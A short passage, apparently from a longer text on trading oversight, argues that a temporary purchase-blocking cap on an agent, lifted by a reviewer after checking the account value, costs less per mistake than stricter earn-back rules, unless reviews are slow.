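An interim cap on an agent should cost less per mistake than these rules do. It usually lasts days, it may block only purchases, and the reviewer can lift it after checking the account value, without waiting for profits to recover. The savings disappear if reviews take too long or if the firm requires an agent to earn back its losses before trading normally again.
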